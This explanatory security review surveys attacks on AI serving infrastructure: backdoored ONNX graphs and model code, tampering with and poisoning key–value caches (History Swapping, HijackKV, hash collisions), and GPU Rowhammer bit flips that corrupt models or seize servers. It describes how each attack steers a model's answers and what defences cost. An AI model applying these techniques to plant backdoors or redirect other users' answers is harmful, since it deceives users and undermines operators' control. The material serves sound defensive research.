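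Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* explains that this warning typically refers to a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Harmless models can have one too. In *security warning on model.onnx*, the user hugging-joe asked the developers of a small text model about the warning on their file. They replied that it was probably a false alarm caused by the model's unusual design, and pointed to their public conversion code. Palo Alto Networks also reports the warning on an NVIDIA model (*nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*) and on what seems to be a small game-playing model (*crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*). Neither entry gives evidence of a working trigger.

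### Defences and their gaps

Safetensors and GGUF files store weights without instructions, so opening one shouldn't run any code. But publishers often keep a pickle copy beside the safer file, and *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. *Beyond F1* (2026) describes another protection, a PyTorch setting that restricts what a pickle file can do. Such restrictions can also block harmless models. Qin and colleagues note that the restricted loader developed in *PickleBall* rejected 51 of 252.

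A data-only format also doesn't restrict which code runs the model. If the user loads safe weights with the publisher's Python code, a backdoor in that code still works.

Leaving trust_remote_code off stops the library from running code that comes with a model. The model will then work only if the library already supports it, which rules out many new models. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers misunderstand the option and think it only allows the library to read a model's description. The setting doesn't cover ONNX graphs or separately installed packages. Briglia and colleagues point out that an attacker could present altered code as a faster version of a popular model and get people to install it from GitHub.

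**Signing.** A digital signature lets the user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It could have exposed the fake OpenAI model, if users had known to expect OpenAI's signature. It doesn't help when the publisher is malicious or an attacker has stolen the signing key. As *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) puts it, a checksum supplied with a malicious file "does not establish benign behavior". (Attestation has the same limit, since it shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe.)

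The signature must also cover every file that affects the computation. Large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file, so signing only the graph leaves the weights unprotected, and signing only the weights would miss ShadowLogic. Schulz and colleagues propose a public registry of fingerprints for complete, trusted graphs. This would work for official releases, but anyone who compresses or converts a model creates a new file with a different fingerprint. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open Source AI* lists the lack of signing standards as one reason backdoors go undetected, and proposes its own standard.

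Scanners can inspect a model's graph or code for unusual structures. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* mentions conditional paths and routes that skip important computations. But attackers can build the trigger check from the same arithmetic that the rest of the model uses, as both research teams did.

People find these backdoors hard to spot too. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and an altered version of the code for two models. The changes affected at most 1.5% of each file. Before anyone mentioned backdoors, most participants preferred the altered versions, and none raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the other. The group was small and had little time, so professional auditors might do better. But the researchers had already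 picked out the right files for the participants, which made the search easier.

An operator can instead monitor the model's hidden states as it runs. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on how these states normally change from layer to layer. It caught every triggered prompt in Qwen3-VL and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal ones. In BLIP, it caught 92.4% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones, which would be a nuisance on a busy service. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the tampering less noticeable by spreading it over several layers.

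**Rebuilding the graph.** The user can discard the supplied code and graph, load only the weights into a trusted implementation, and export a new graph. This would remove both teams' backdoors, which depend on added logic, not changes to the original weights. The method requires a trusted implementation of the same architecture, and it doesn't remove backdoors in the weights.

Rebuilding is also only safe if the compiler has not been tampered with. An inspector can compare the compiled graph with the original design, but ordinary optimisation changes graphs too. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of ONNX's optimiser on more than 500 models, where it changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classifiers. The inspector would therefore have to distinguish a hidden branch from many harmless differences. Childress and colleagues recommend build tools that always produce the same output from the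 same source, so that any unexplained difference stands out.

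## Can stored or transferred key–value caches be tampered with?

Anyone who can write to a stored key–value cache, or to an unprotected connection that carries one, can change a model's answer without changing the user's prompt. In one kind of shared service, an ordinary customer can do this just by sending requests. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on open models they ran themselves, but nobody is known to have used either against a live service.

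### How servers reuse and share caches

Many requests to a language model begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a manual. Prefix caching lets the server process that text once and reuse its keys and values. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the server divides each prompt into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and computes a hash for each full block:

hash of block i = H(hash of block i − 1, tokens in block i, extra values)

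Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so it depends on all the text up to the end of that block. The extra values identify anything else that affects the result, such as an image or a LoRA adapter. For example, if each block holds four tokens and a new 14-token prompt shares its first ten with an earlier prompt, the server reuses the first two blocks and computes the remaining six tokens, because the third block matches only in part.

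According to Zhang and colleagues, vLLM shares cached blocks between users by default. One customer's request can therefore speed up another's.

*KVServe* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that operators move caches to other storage because GPU memory is too small to hold every cache that might be useful later. LMCache is a widely used open-source program for this. Its developers list local disks, remote disks and Redis, a networked database, among the places it can store caches (*LMCache*, 2025).

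Disaggregated serving also moves caches between machines, even if the server never reuses them. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) names Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, which runs on Mooncake, as a large service that works this way. The paper calculates that the cache of a 100,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B is 48 GB and would take 960 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit link.

### One cache from prefill to decode

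Suppose a customer sends a 10,000-token contract to a service that runs Qwen3-8B. A prefill machine produces a cache of about 1.4 GiB and saves it to an external store. A decode machine later loads the cache to generate the answer.

| Where the cache is | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the prefill machine | The machine's operator, a plugin in the serving process, or an intruder |
| Link to the store | Anyone who controls an unprotected part of the network |
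| External store | The store's administrators, anyone with write permission or a stolen password, and every serving machine that saves caches there |
| Link to the decode machine | Anyone who controls an unprotected part of the network |
| Memory of the decode machine | The machine's operator, a plugin, an intruder, and any machine allowed to write there directly |

(Another customer on the same hardware would have to cause memory errors.)

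The store is probably the best place to tamper with a cache, because an entry can stay there long after the conversation that produced it, and a change affects every request that reuses it. A hash like vLLM's wouldn't reveal the change, because it identifies the text the entry belongs to but doesn't cover the keys and values.

Some systems send the cache directly to the decode machine. In the Perplexity system that Licker and colleagues describe, the decode machine reserves pages of memory and tells the prefill machine which ones to fill. The prefill machine then writes each layer's keys and values into those pages as soon as they are ready. The decode machine starts once it has counted the expected number of completed writes, which shows that the data has arrived but not that it is correct.

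A compromised prefill machine might also be able to damage other customers' caches, because the access key it receives covers a whole region of the decode machine's memory. The page numbers only indicate where in that region to write. To prevent accidental overwrites after a user cancels a request, the decode machine in Perplexity's system doesn't reuse the pages until the prefill machine confirms that it has stopped writing, but a compromised prefill machine could send that confirmation and keep writing.

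### What the software protects by default

vLLM leaves cache transfers unprotected, like the rest of its traffic between machines. By default, vLLM sets the transfer address to the local machine, so the operator has to change the setting to use a second one.

LMCache now offers encryption for its remote store. According to LMCache (2026), many customers' caches can end up in one shared store, where a wrongly configured storage bucket or an administrator from another team could expose all of them. The encryption is meant only to stop someone who can read the remote storage from understanding its contents. Caches in the GPU and in the server's ordinary memory remain unencrypted.

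This encryption would detect changes to an entry only if it included an authentication tag. The connection to the store also needs protection. A sample LMCache configuration uses a plain Redis address, which specifies a connection without TLS.

It is less clear whether caches in Mooncake and NVIDIA Dynamo can be tampered with. LMCache (2025) describes Mooncake's store as a master service that allocates space and a client that runs inside each vLLM process. Mooncake can move data with the same kind of direct memory writes as Perplexity's system. The access keys for these writes control who can make them, but they don't encrypt the data or reveal whether someone altered it in transit. Dynamo can use vLLM as its engine and LMCache as its cache, and NVIDIA lists shared file systems and cloud storage among the places where that cache can be stored. An operator who combines these programs presumably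 has to secure each connection separately.

Attackers could also reach a supposedly private cache-transfer service through a flaw in vLLM. The flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only when operators used a particular transfer method with the older engine, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates it as moderate because Red Hat's products isolate vLLM machines by default.

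Two records from 2026 describe similar problems elsewhere. vuln.today lists a critical flaw in LMCache's distributed mode that let anyone who could reach its network port run code on the server. LMCache's official container images made this worse by running with full root privileges. *CVE-2026-76850* describes a flaw in LMDeploy, another serving program. Its disaggregated mode accepted messages from unauthenticated machines and could run code hidden in them. LMDeploy fixed this in version 0.16.0.

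Like the other flaws that let outsiders run code, these suggest that outsiders can reach cache services, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would use that access to alter activations.

### Swapping in another conversation

History Swapping, the attack in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, requires an attacker who can read and write cached keys and values in storage or as they move between devices. The attacker runs the same model on a different topic and saves the resulting cache. While the victim's model is generating its answer, the attacker replaces the most recent part of its cache with a block from the saved one.

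The researchers tested this on four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every test used the same two prompts. The victim asked for a technical explanation of espresso extraction, and the attacker's cache came from an explanation of the life cycle of a star. The researchers varied four other things:

- the maximum length of the answer (1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens);
- when the swap happened (20%, 40% or 60% of the way through);
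- how much of the cache it replaced (25%, 50% or 75%);
- which layers it affected (all of them, the first quarter or the last quarter).

The attack changed the topic in 64 of the 324 combinations, and in all 64 the attacker had overwritten every layer. If a third of the runs overwrote every layer, as the design implies, about 59% of those succeeded. The overall rate of 20% therefore understates what an attacker with full access could do. The researchers tried overwriting only a quarter of the layers or all of them, so the results don't show whether half would be enough.

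The effects were hard to predict. In one series of tests on Qwen3-8B, the researchers varied only how much of the cache they replaced. When they replaced 25%, the model wrote about coffee for roughly 800 more tokens before turning to stars. When they replaced 50%, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. When they replaced 75%, it switched to stars at once but still produced a neat table about espresso near the end. The table had probably been part of the model's plan before the swap, and the untouched part of the cache preserved it.

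This is good evidence that a large enough overwrite can redirect a model without making its text incoherent, but weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve in practice. The 324 runs are all variations on one pair of prompts. Coffee and stars are also such different topics that a reader would notice the change immediately. The researchers did not try to insert a believable lie or get past a refusal.

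They also changed the cache in the middle of an answer, but an attacker who tampered with a store would usually do so before the answer began. It would be simpler for that attacker to replace the whole entry with the cache of a prompt they had written, which would have the same effect as replacing the victim's prompt. They would need either the model's weights, to compute the new cache, or a copy of an entry that the service had produced for them.

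### Poisoning a cache with ordinary requests

Zhang and colleagues' HijackKV attack does not require write access to the cache. It depends on position-independent caching, in which a server reuses the keys and values of a passage wherever that passage appears. This saves more computation than prefix caching. For example, if two users submit the same three documents in different orders, position-independent caching can reuse the keys and values for all three, whereas prefix caching may reuse none.

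The weakness is that a passage's keys and values depend on the text before it as well as on its own words. Suppose a company's assistant often receives the company's list of frequently asked questions. The attack would work as follows:

1. The attacker submits a specially prepared string of tokens followed by the list.
2. The server computes keys and values for the list, and the attacker's string influences them.
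3. The server stores these keys and values under the list's own tokens.
4. Another user submits the list with a question. The server finds a match and reuses the stored numbers.

The second user's prompt never contains the attacker's string, so a filter that checks the prompt would find nothing wrong.

Strict prefix matching prevents this because the server would reuse the list's cache only for a prompt that began with the same string. Zhang and colleagues prove that the stored numbers then equal the ones the server would have computed. An attacker who fills the cache first can speed up the next user's request but can't change the answer. Position-independent matching allows reuse even when the earlier text differs. The researchers found that different openings typically changed a passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%, while 20% noise was enough to alter the output.

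The researchers tested the attack on 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets, two of them medical. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and searched for a string that would make the model give it, usually with full access to a copy of the model. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each. By default, 30% of the victim's context came from the cache. Most of the caching methods they tested recomputed 10% of the reused tokens to recover some of the accuracy lost by reusing a passage in a new context.

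Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94%, but their detailed results show that this counts any change in the answer as a success. The attacker's chosen answer appeared about 90% of the time. The table shows how often it appeared in each test, with ranges covering different models or caching methods.

| Test | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Default settings, three models, four datasets | 75–100% |
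| Only 10% of the victim's context came from the cache | 53–81% |
| The server recomputed 50% of the reused tokens | 31–49% |
| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text came before the question | 46–48% |
| String prepared on Llama-3.1-8B, used on six other models | 9–46% |

The last test matters most for closed models, because an attacker can't search for a string on a model they don't have. A string prepared on Llama-3.1-8B produced the chosen answer 35–38% of the time on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, but only 9–14% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Across the six models, 62–97% of answers changed in some way, so an attacker who only wanted to spoil answers would need to know less about the target model.

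Two cruder attacks, which require no knowledge of the model's weights, also sometimes worked. With a plain instruction to output the wrong answer in place of the prepared string, the model gave that answer 17.5% of the time. Using a paragraph of ordinary false information instead raised the rate to 23.5%.

The main experiments assumed that the attacker's version of the passage would get into the cache. In a real service, a popular passage would often be there already, and an obscure one might never be requested again. Zhang and colleagues think the attack best suits moderately popular material, such as shared code or internal documents. They suggest that an attacker could time the server's replies to find out whether a passage is cached. In a preliminary test, one query gave the right answer 81% of the time, though the query itself can put the passage in the cache and so prevent the attack.

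The attacker also has to guess what the victim will ask, since the researchers prepared a separate string for each question. But the guess doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still succeeded 94% of the time when the researchers reworded each question in five ways.

The researchers ran all their experiments offline and reported their findings to a company that sells this kind of caching. A service is exposed only if it reuses passages regardless of position and shares them between users who don't trust each other, and it is unclear how many services do both. LMCache's listed features include reuse beyond prefixes, and NVIDIA's *LMCache Integration in Dynamo* describes reusing any repeated text across a company's servers. vLLM on its own officially supports reusing only exact prefixes, according to a reply in *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*.

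Where both conditions hold, the attacker may have no easier way to attack. They can submit the shared document before the victim does, but they can't change the document, the victim's prompt or the server's software.

### When the lookup finds the wrong entry

Strict prefix matching is safe only if the server compares the whole prefix. In practice it compares hashes of prefixes, and two different texts can have the same hash. If an attacker finds such a collision, the server may answer the victim's prompt with keys and values computed from the attacker's prompt.

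Early versions of vLLM made this easier because they used Python's built-in hash function, which is meant for speed. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* explains that Python 3.12 gave one of the inputs a fixed, predictable value, so an attacker who knew a prompt in use could try to construct another that collided with it. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 2.6 out of 10. vLLM fixed it in version 0.7.2, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) lists no known exploitation.

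Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, a hash function for which nobody knows how to find collisions. The change adds very little computing time. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, the developer who proposed it measured 3.64 milliseconds to hash 50,000 tokens on a laptop chip, compared with 0.83 milliseconds for the old function. vLLM still offers a faster hash without this protection, with a warning that a collision could leak private information between customers.

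AIBrix, which manages groups of vLLM servers, had a similar problem because version 0.2.0 used a predictable starting value for its hashes. *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse* (kexinoh, 2025), which reported the problem, recommended a secret random value instead. This would let the servers keep sharing caches but stop outsiders from working out collisions.

LMCache had a weakness in how it identified images. Image tokens are only placeholders, so the server needs a hash of each image to tell them apart. A function in LMCache shortened that hash, apparently to 16 bits. If so, any two images would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of sharing a hash, and an attacker could find a match for a known image by trying slightly altered pictures on their own computer. VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning* rates the flaw 7.4 out of 10 and describes it as reachable over a network. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813*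 (2026) rates it 1.1 and lists local access and considerable skill as requirements. The low score seems inconsistent with such a short hash, unless the difficulty lies in reaching a cache that other people use.

Some services also keep a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them to anyone who asks a similar question. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant a bad answer in this cache by making an unrelated-looking query match the victim's. These attacks don't touch activations, but where a service has both kinds of cache, they may well be simpler than tampering with the key–value cache.

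### What protection costs

vLLM accepts a cache salt with each request, a value that the server adds to the hash so that only requests with the same salt can share cache entries. vLLM's developers introduced salts to stop customers from learning about each other's prompts through response times, but a secret salt would also make it much harder for one customer to deliberately cause a hash collision with another customer's entries.

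vLLM adds the salt only to the first block. This is enough for prefix caching because every later hash depends on the first. A position-independent cache looks up each passage separately, so it would need the salt in every passage's hash. With a different salt for each customer, HijackKV could no longer cross from one to another. Colleagues who share a salt could still attack each other, and internal documents are among the targets that suit the attack best.

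vLLM describes salts as protection that doesn't compromise performance. That is true of the lookup, but separating customers means losing reuse between them. If 100 customers asked Qwen3-8B about the same 10,000-token public document, a shared cache would process it once and store 1.4 GiB. Separate caches would process it 100 times and store about 140 GiB. Customers who mostly send private text would lose much less.

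The operator could keep some of the benefit by processing public documents itself and letting customers read those cache entries but not create them. The model would have to process each document without any customer's text in front of it. Zhang and colleagues say that their attack is less applicable to systems that encode passages independently in this way.

Recomputing more of each reused passage also weakens the attack. With one method, raising the recomputed share from 20% to 80% cut the attacker's success rate from 73% to 11.5%, but made the recomputation overhead 3.5 times as large. At 80%, the server is redoing most of the work that the cache was supposed to save. Zhang and colleagues also suggest recomputing part of a passage and rejecting the stored version if it differs too much. Since harmless openings change the keys by about half, it may be hard to set a limit that catches attacks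 without rejecting most legitimate entries.

An authentication tag on each block would protect caches in the store and on the network. The tag should cover the block's hash and the model's identity as well as the keys and values. Otherwise an attacker could swap two genuine entries and both would pass the check.

The tags are tiny, but the machines have to process the whole cache to make and check them. At 400 gigabits per second, each end must process 50 GB every second. There may be time for this, because computing each layer can take longer than sending its cache, and the two happen in parallel. For a 16,000-token prompt to a large Qwen3 model, Licker and colleagues measured 9.9 milliseconds to compute each layer and 1.6 to send its cache. On slower connections, the network delays the cache more than the check would. Liu and colleagues found that transfers took 16–60% of the total time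 at 10 to 50 gigabits per second, and at those speeds a processor has less data to check each second.

Tags do nothing against HijackKV, because the server computes the poisoned entry itself and would give it a valid tag.

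## Can attackers flip bits in the memory of AI accelerators?

On some NVIDIA workstation cards, a technique called Rowhammer lets one customer's program corrupt the data of another customer sharing the card, by causing errors in memory the program has no permission to write to. Researchers have used the same errors to take over the whole computer. Published tests found no such errors on the A100 and A30, two data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory, the kind that most large-model serving uses.

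### How reading memory can change it

An accelerator's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which makes cells in nearby rows lose a little charge. If a program activates a row often enough, a nearby bit flips. The program never accesses the row that changes, so the usual permission checks don't stop it.

Charge also leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals. An attacker has to fit all the row activations in before the next refresh. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory, refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. The weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

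Many memory chips have a second protection, called target row refresh. The chip tracks the rows that programs activate most and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows. On the A6000 the limit seems to be 16, and bits flipped only when the researchers hammered at least 17. With 24 rows, the card could still activate each one about 16,000 times between refreshes, which was enough to flip bits.

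### One, two and three flipped bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each word of memory. The kind on these workstation cards corrects one wrong bit and detects two. A toy version stores a single bit as four copies, so the only valid words are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory should hold 0000:

| Flipped bits | Word in memory | What ECC does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Changes it to 0000, the nearest valid word | Correct data |
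| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid words are equally near | The program normally stops |
| 3 | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, the nearest valid word | Wrong data and no warning |

With three flips, the correction changes the one bit that was still right.

Real codes need far fewer check bits. NVIDIA doesn't publish the code it uses, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from experiments that one byte of check bits protects every 16 bytes of data. An attacker therefore needs two flips within the same 16 bytes to cause an error that ECC can't repair, and at least three to change data silently.

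### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. With error correction (ECC) off, the researchers spent 30 hours on each of four memory banks in an A6000 and found eight bit flips. They found none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. Even one flip, in the right bit of a weight, was enough to ruin an image classifier.

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables instead, which keep programs apart by telling the card where each program's data is in physical memory. If a flipped bit changes an entry so that it points to another page table, which the attacker can then edit, the attacker can give their own program access to all the card's memory.

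The GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks also reached the computer's main memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both work only if the IOMMU is off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device can use, and many computers leave it off by default. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also found more than 1,100 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

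In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the computer even with the IOMMU on. They used the compromised card to corrupt data that NVIDIA's driver trusts, and gained root access, which means full control of the operating system.

All these attacks needed ECC to be off, because they produced too few flips to put two or three in the same protected word. Earlier attacks activated the rows next to the target only as often as the decoy rows that fill up the tracker. GPUThor produced far more flips by concentrating on the rows next to the target, which it activated 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The table gives the flip counts that Lin and colleagues list for each attack with ECC off.

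| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Took over a computer with an RTX 3060, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Took over the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Read and wrote the computer's main memory, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Took over the computer |
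| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Took over the computer |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Took over the computer |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Took over the computer, later also with ECC on |

The GPUThor figures come from hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. Across the four cards, GPUThor reports 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triples, so cards of the same generation can differ a great deal.

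### Attacks with error correction on

The researchers counted the 387 double and two triple flips with ECC off, so the counts show which errors ECC would have had to handle. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. On that GPU, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it silently changed into different wrong data.

A detected error still stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The A6000 had about one such error an hour. If each reset took 0.3 hours, as one study of a large GPU system found, the card would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

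The researchers also gained root access with ECC on, in two ways. The first used the triple flip, which redirected a page-table entry without triggering an error and worked even with the IOMMU on. The second used detected errors. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one, which was long enough to take over a computer whose IOMMU was off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

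Finding suitable flips without crashing the card took about four days, and the final step took under two minutes. The attack that works with the IOMMU on depends on a single triple flip, so it is unclear how many other A6000 cards are vulnerable. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that attackers could gain root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000.

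In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended ECC as the defence (The Hacker News, 2025). It updated its advice in August 2026 and now recommends that operators combine ECC with the IOMMU and not treat ECC as a complete defence, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium. NVIDIA also advises them to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each card, and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone won't fix the problem.

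Monitoring should catch a careless attacker, since heavy hammering causes many corrected errors. But the counter for these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and an undetected triple flip doesn't trigger the card's procedure for replacing a faulty row.

### What control of the card allows

A Rowhammer attacker who changes a victim's data directly can flip only the bits that happen to be weak, so they can't write a chosen vector. An attacker who gains control of the page tables can write any values to the card's memory, including a complete replacement for someone's key–value cache.

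Attackers can also do simpler things than edit activations. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights out of the GPU's memory. They also changed one instruction in a math library, which cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed the same, so checking them would not have revealed the tampering.

An attacker with root access can also change prompts and answers, like any other intruder on the server. Rowhammer then matters as a way to gain that access, and training a model to tolerate a few flipped bits would not help against someone who can rewrite its weights or replace its output.

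With ECC off, attackers can gain this control quickly. The whole attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on the four cards tested in GPUThor, compared with up to 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

### What an attacker needs

The attacker must be able to run their own code on the card, which someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't do. More likely attackers are a customer who rents time on a shared card and someone who writes a malicious plugin or model file. The plugin writer already has code on the server, but might use Rowhammer to get from a restricted account to full control. This doesn't require another customer on the card.

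An attacker can directly corrupt another customer's data only if it is in the same memory bank as the attacker's own. This can happen under time-slicing, in which customers take turns on the card (for 250 milliseconds each by default in some tools) while their data stays in memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, so customers never share a bank. Its confidential computing mode gives one customer the whole card. Lin and colleagues report in GPUHammer that both features block their attack on another customer's data. EGI SVG (2026), which issues security advice for European research computing, recommends not sharing these cards between customers.

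The victim's data must also be on a weak cell. In GPUHammer, the attacker arranged this through a memory manager that immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program that requests it. Weights and key–value caches are easier targets than short-lived hidden states, because a hidden state would probably have to still be in memory when the victim's turn on the card ended.

ECC is often off on workstation cards because it uses memory and slows programs. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and has slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers had it off by default on A4000 and A6000 cards, and the provider that supplied three of the cards for GPUThor didn't let customers turn it on.

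### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and NVIDIA uses it in data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100. GPUHammer found no bit flips in four banks of an A100. GPUThor's stronger method found none on an A30, which also uses HBM, or on several newer cards with other kinds of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs in one test were vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory withstood the attacks.

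These results don't show that HBM is immune. The GPUThor researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each card where they found no flips, including the A30. Testing many chips is hard because GPU memory is soldered in place, according to the GPUHammer project's website. Low early counts can also be misleading. On four banks of the A6000, GPUHammer found eight flips and GPUThor found 57,247.

HBM cells can flip. In laboratory tests that Lin and colleagues cite in GPUHammer, bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU flipped after about 20,000 row activations. The A6000 needed fewer, but a card that can perform hundreds of thousands of activations between refreshes could still reach that number. An attack on a working GPU must also get past the memory's own protections, which may differ from those in GDDR6. The A100's memory has ECC built into the chips, so single flips might have occurred without the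 researchers seeing them.

The H100 and newer cards also have ECC inside their memory chips. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, this ECC turns on automatically on cards that support it. It makes attacks harder, but three flips in one protected word could still defeat it. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues argue that silent triple flips would give an attacker control of an A100 too, because its ECC is no stronger. However, their experiments didn't produce any such flips on a card with HBM.

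So far, the danger has been demonstrated for workstation cards that run untrusted code. Operators of HBM cards have less reason to worry, though a better hammering method could change that, as one did for operators relying on ECC.

### Faults that need physical access

An attacker with physical access to the hardware can cause errors without Rowhammer. A brief drop in the supply voltage or an electromagnetic pulse from a nearby coil can make a chip compute a wrong result. A laser can target a much smaller area, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's packaging first. These methods can alter a number while the chip is computing it, so they could change activations directly, including ones that never reach main memory.

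These attacks require physical access, so they are more relevant to small devices than to data centres. An attacker can buy or steal a camera with a neural network inside and work on it undisturbed. To do the same to a hosted language model, they would have to attach equipment to a server in a guarded building. Software can also change the voltage or clock speed of some processors without physical access, but this normally requires administrator rights.

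## What does a flipped bit do to a running language model?

A single random bit flip usually leaves a language model's answer unchanged or still correct, although flipping one particular bit of a number can turn the answer into gibberish. In simulations where the attacker chose the bit, one flip made a model pick the attacker's answer to a multiple-choice question, and another made a medical chatbot answer a patient based on symptoms the attacker had typed.

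Researchers have carried out only some of these attacks with physical bit flips. The most complete demonstration on a GPU changed a model's weights rather than its activations.

### What one flip does to one number

Serving programs usually store activations and caches in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. The first bit is the sign, s. The next eight bits are the exponent, read as a whole number E, which sets the scale. The last seven are the mantissa, read as a whole number M, which sets the digits.

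value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

For example, 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so s = 0, E = 126 and M = 64. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes this value. Bits are numbered from 15 on the left to 0 on the right.

| Bit flipped | Stored pattern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign (bit 15) | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |
| Top exponent bit (bit 14) | 0 11111110 1000000 | About 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
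| Top mantissa bit (bit 6) | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit (bit 0) | 0 01111110 1000001 | About 0.754 |

Flipping the top exponent bit raises or lowers E by 128. A number smaller than 1 becomes enormous, and a number of 2 or more shrinks almost to zero. A number from 1 up to 2 becomes either infinity or "not a number", an error value that spreads to every result computed from it.

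Suppose the 0.75 is part of a cached value, and a later token gives that position 2% of its attention. Changing it to 0.5 shifts the token's attention result by only 0.005, but changing it to 2.6 × 10³⁸ shifts the result by about 5 × 10³⁶, far more than all the other positions contribute.

A small shift may still change the text. If the server always picks the token with the highest score, the output changes only where the shift reverses the order of the top two candidates, which is most likely when they are nearly tied. One different token can then change the rest of the answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

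### Which random errors vanish and which spread

Most random flips don't visibly change the model's output. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the numbers a GPU was processing while it ran six small models. 78% of runs with one flip finished with exactly the normal output, compared with 14% of runs with eight flips.

Many of the failed runs crashed. GPU instructions handle memory addresses as well as activations, and a wrong address often stops the program. Experiments that flip bits only in activations or weights miss these crashes and so understate how often a random hardware error would be obvious.

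Silent changes to the output came mostly from flips that changed a number by a large amount. These tests used 32-bit registers, in which the top exponent bit is bit 30. Flipping that bit changed the output without a crash in about 24% of runs on the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with under 1% for a low-order bit. Sign flips did much less damage than flips of the top exponent bit.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how accuracy changed when they flipped one bit per question in either an activation or a weight. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions. Average accuracy on a test fell by at most about five percentage points.

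That average combines bits with very different effects. One of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, normally scored 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation cut its score to 63%, while flipping other bits left it above 80%. These models used FP16, a 16-bit format in which flipping the top exponent bit changes a number by a factor of 65,536. The same flip changes a number by far more in BF16, which has a longer exponent. BF16 recovered from errors least well of the formats Huang and colleagues compared.

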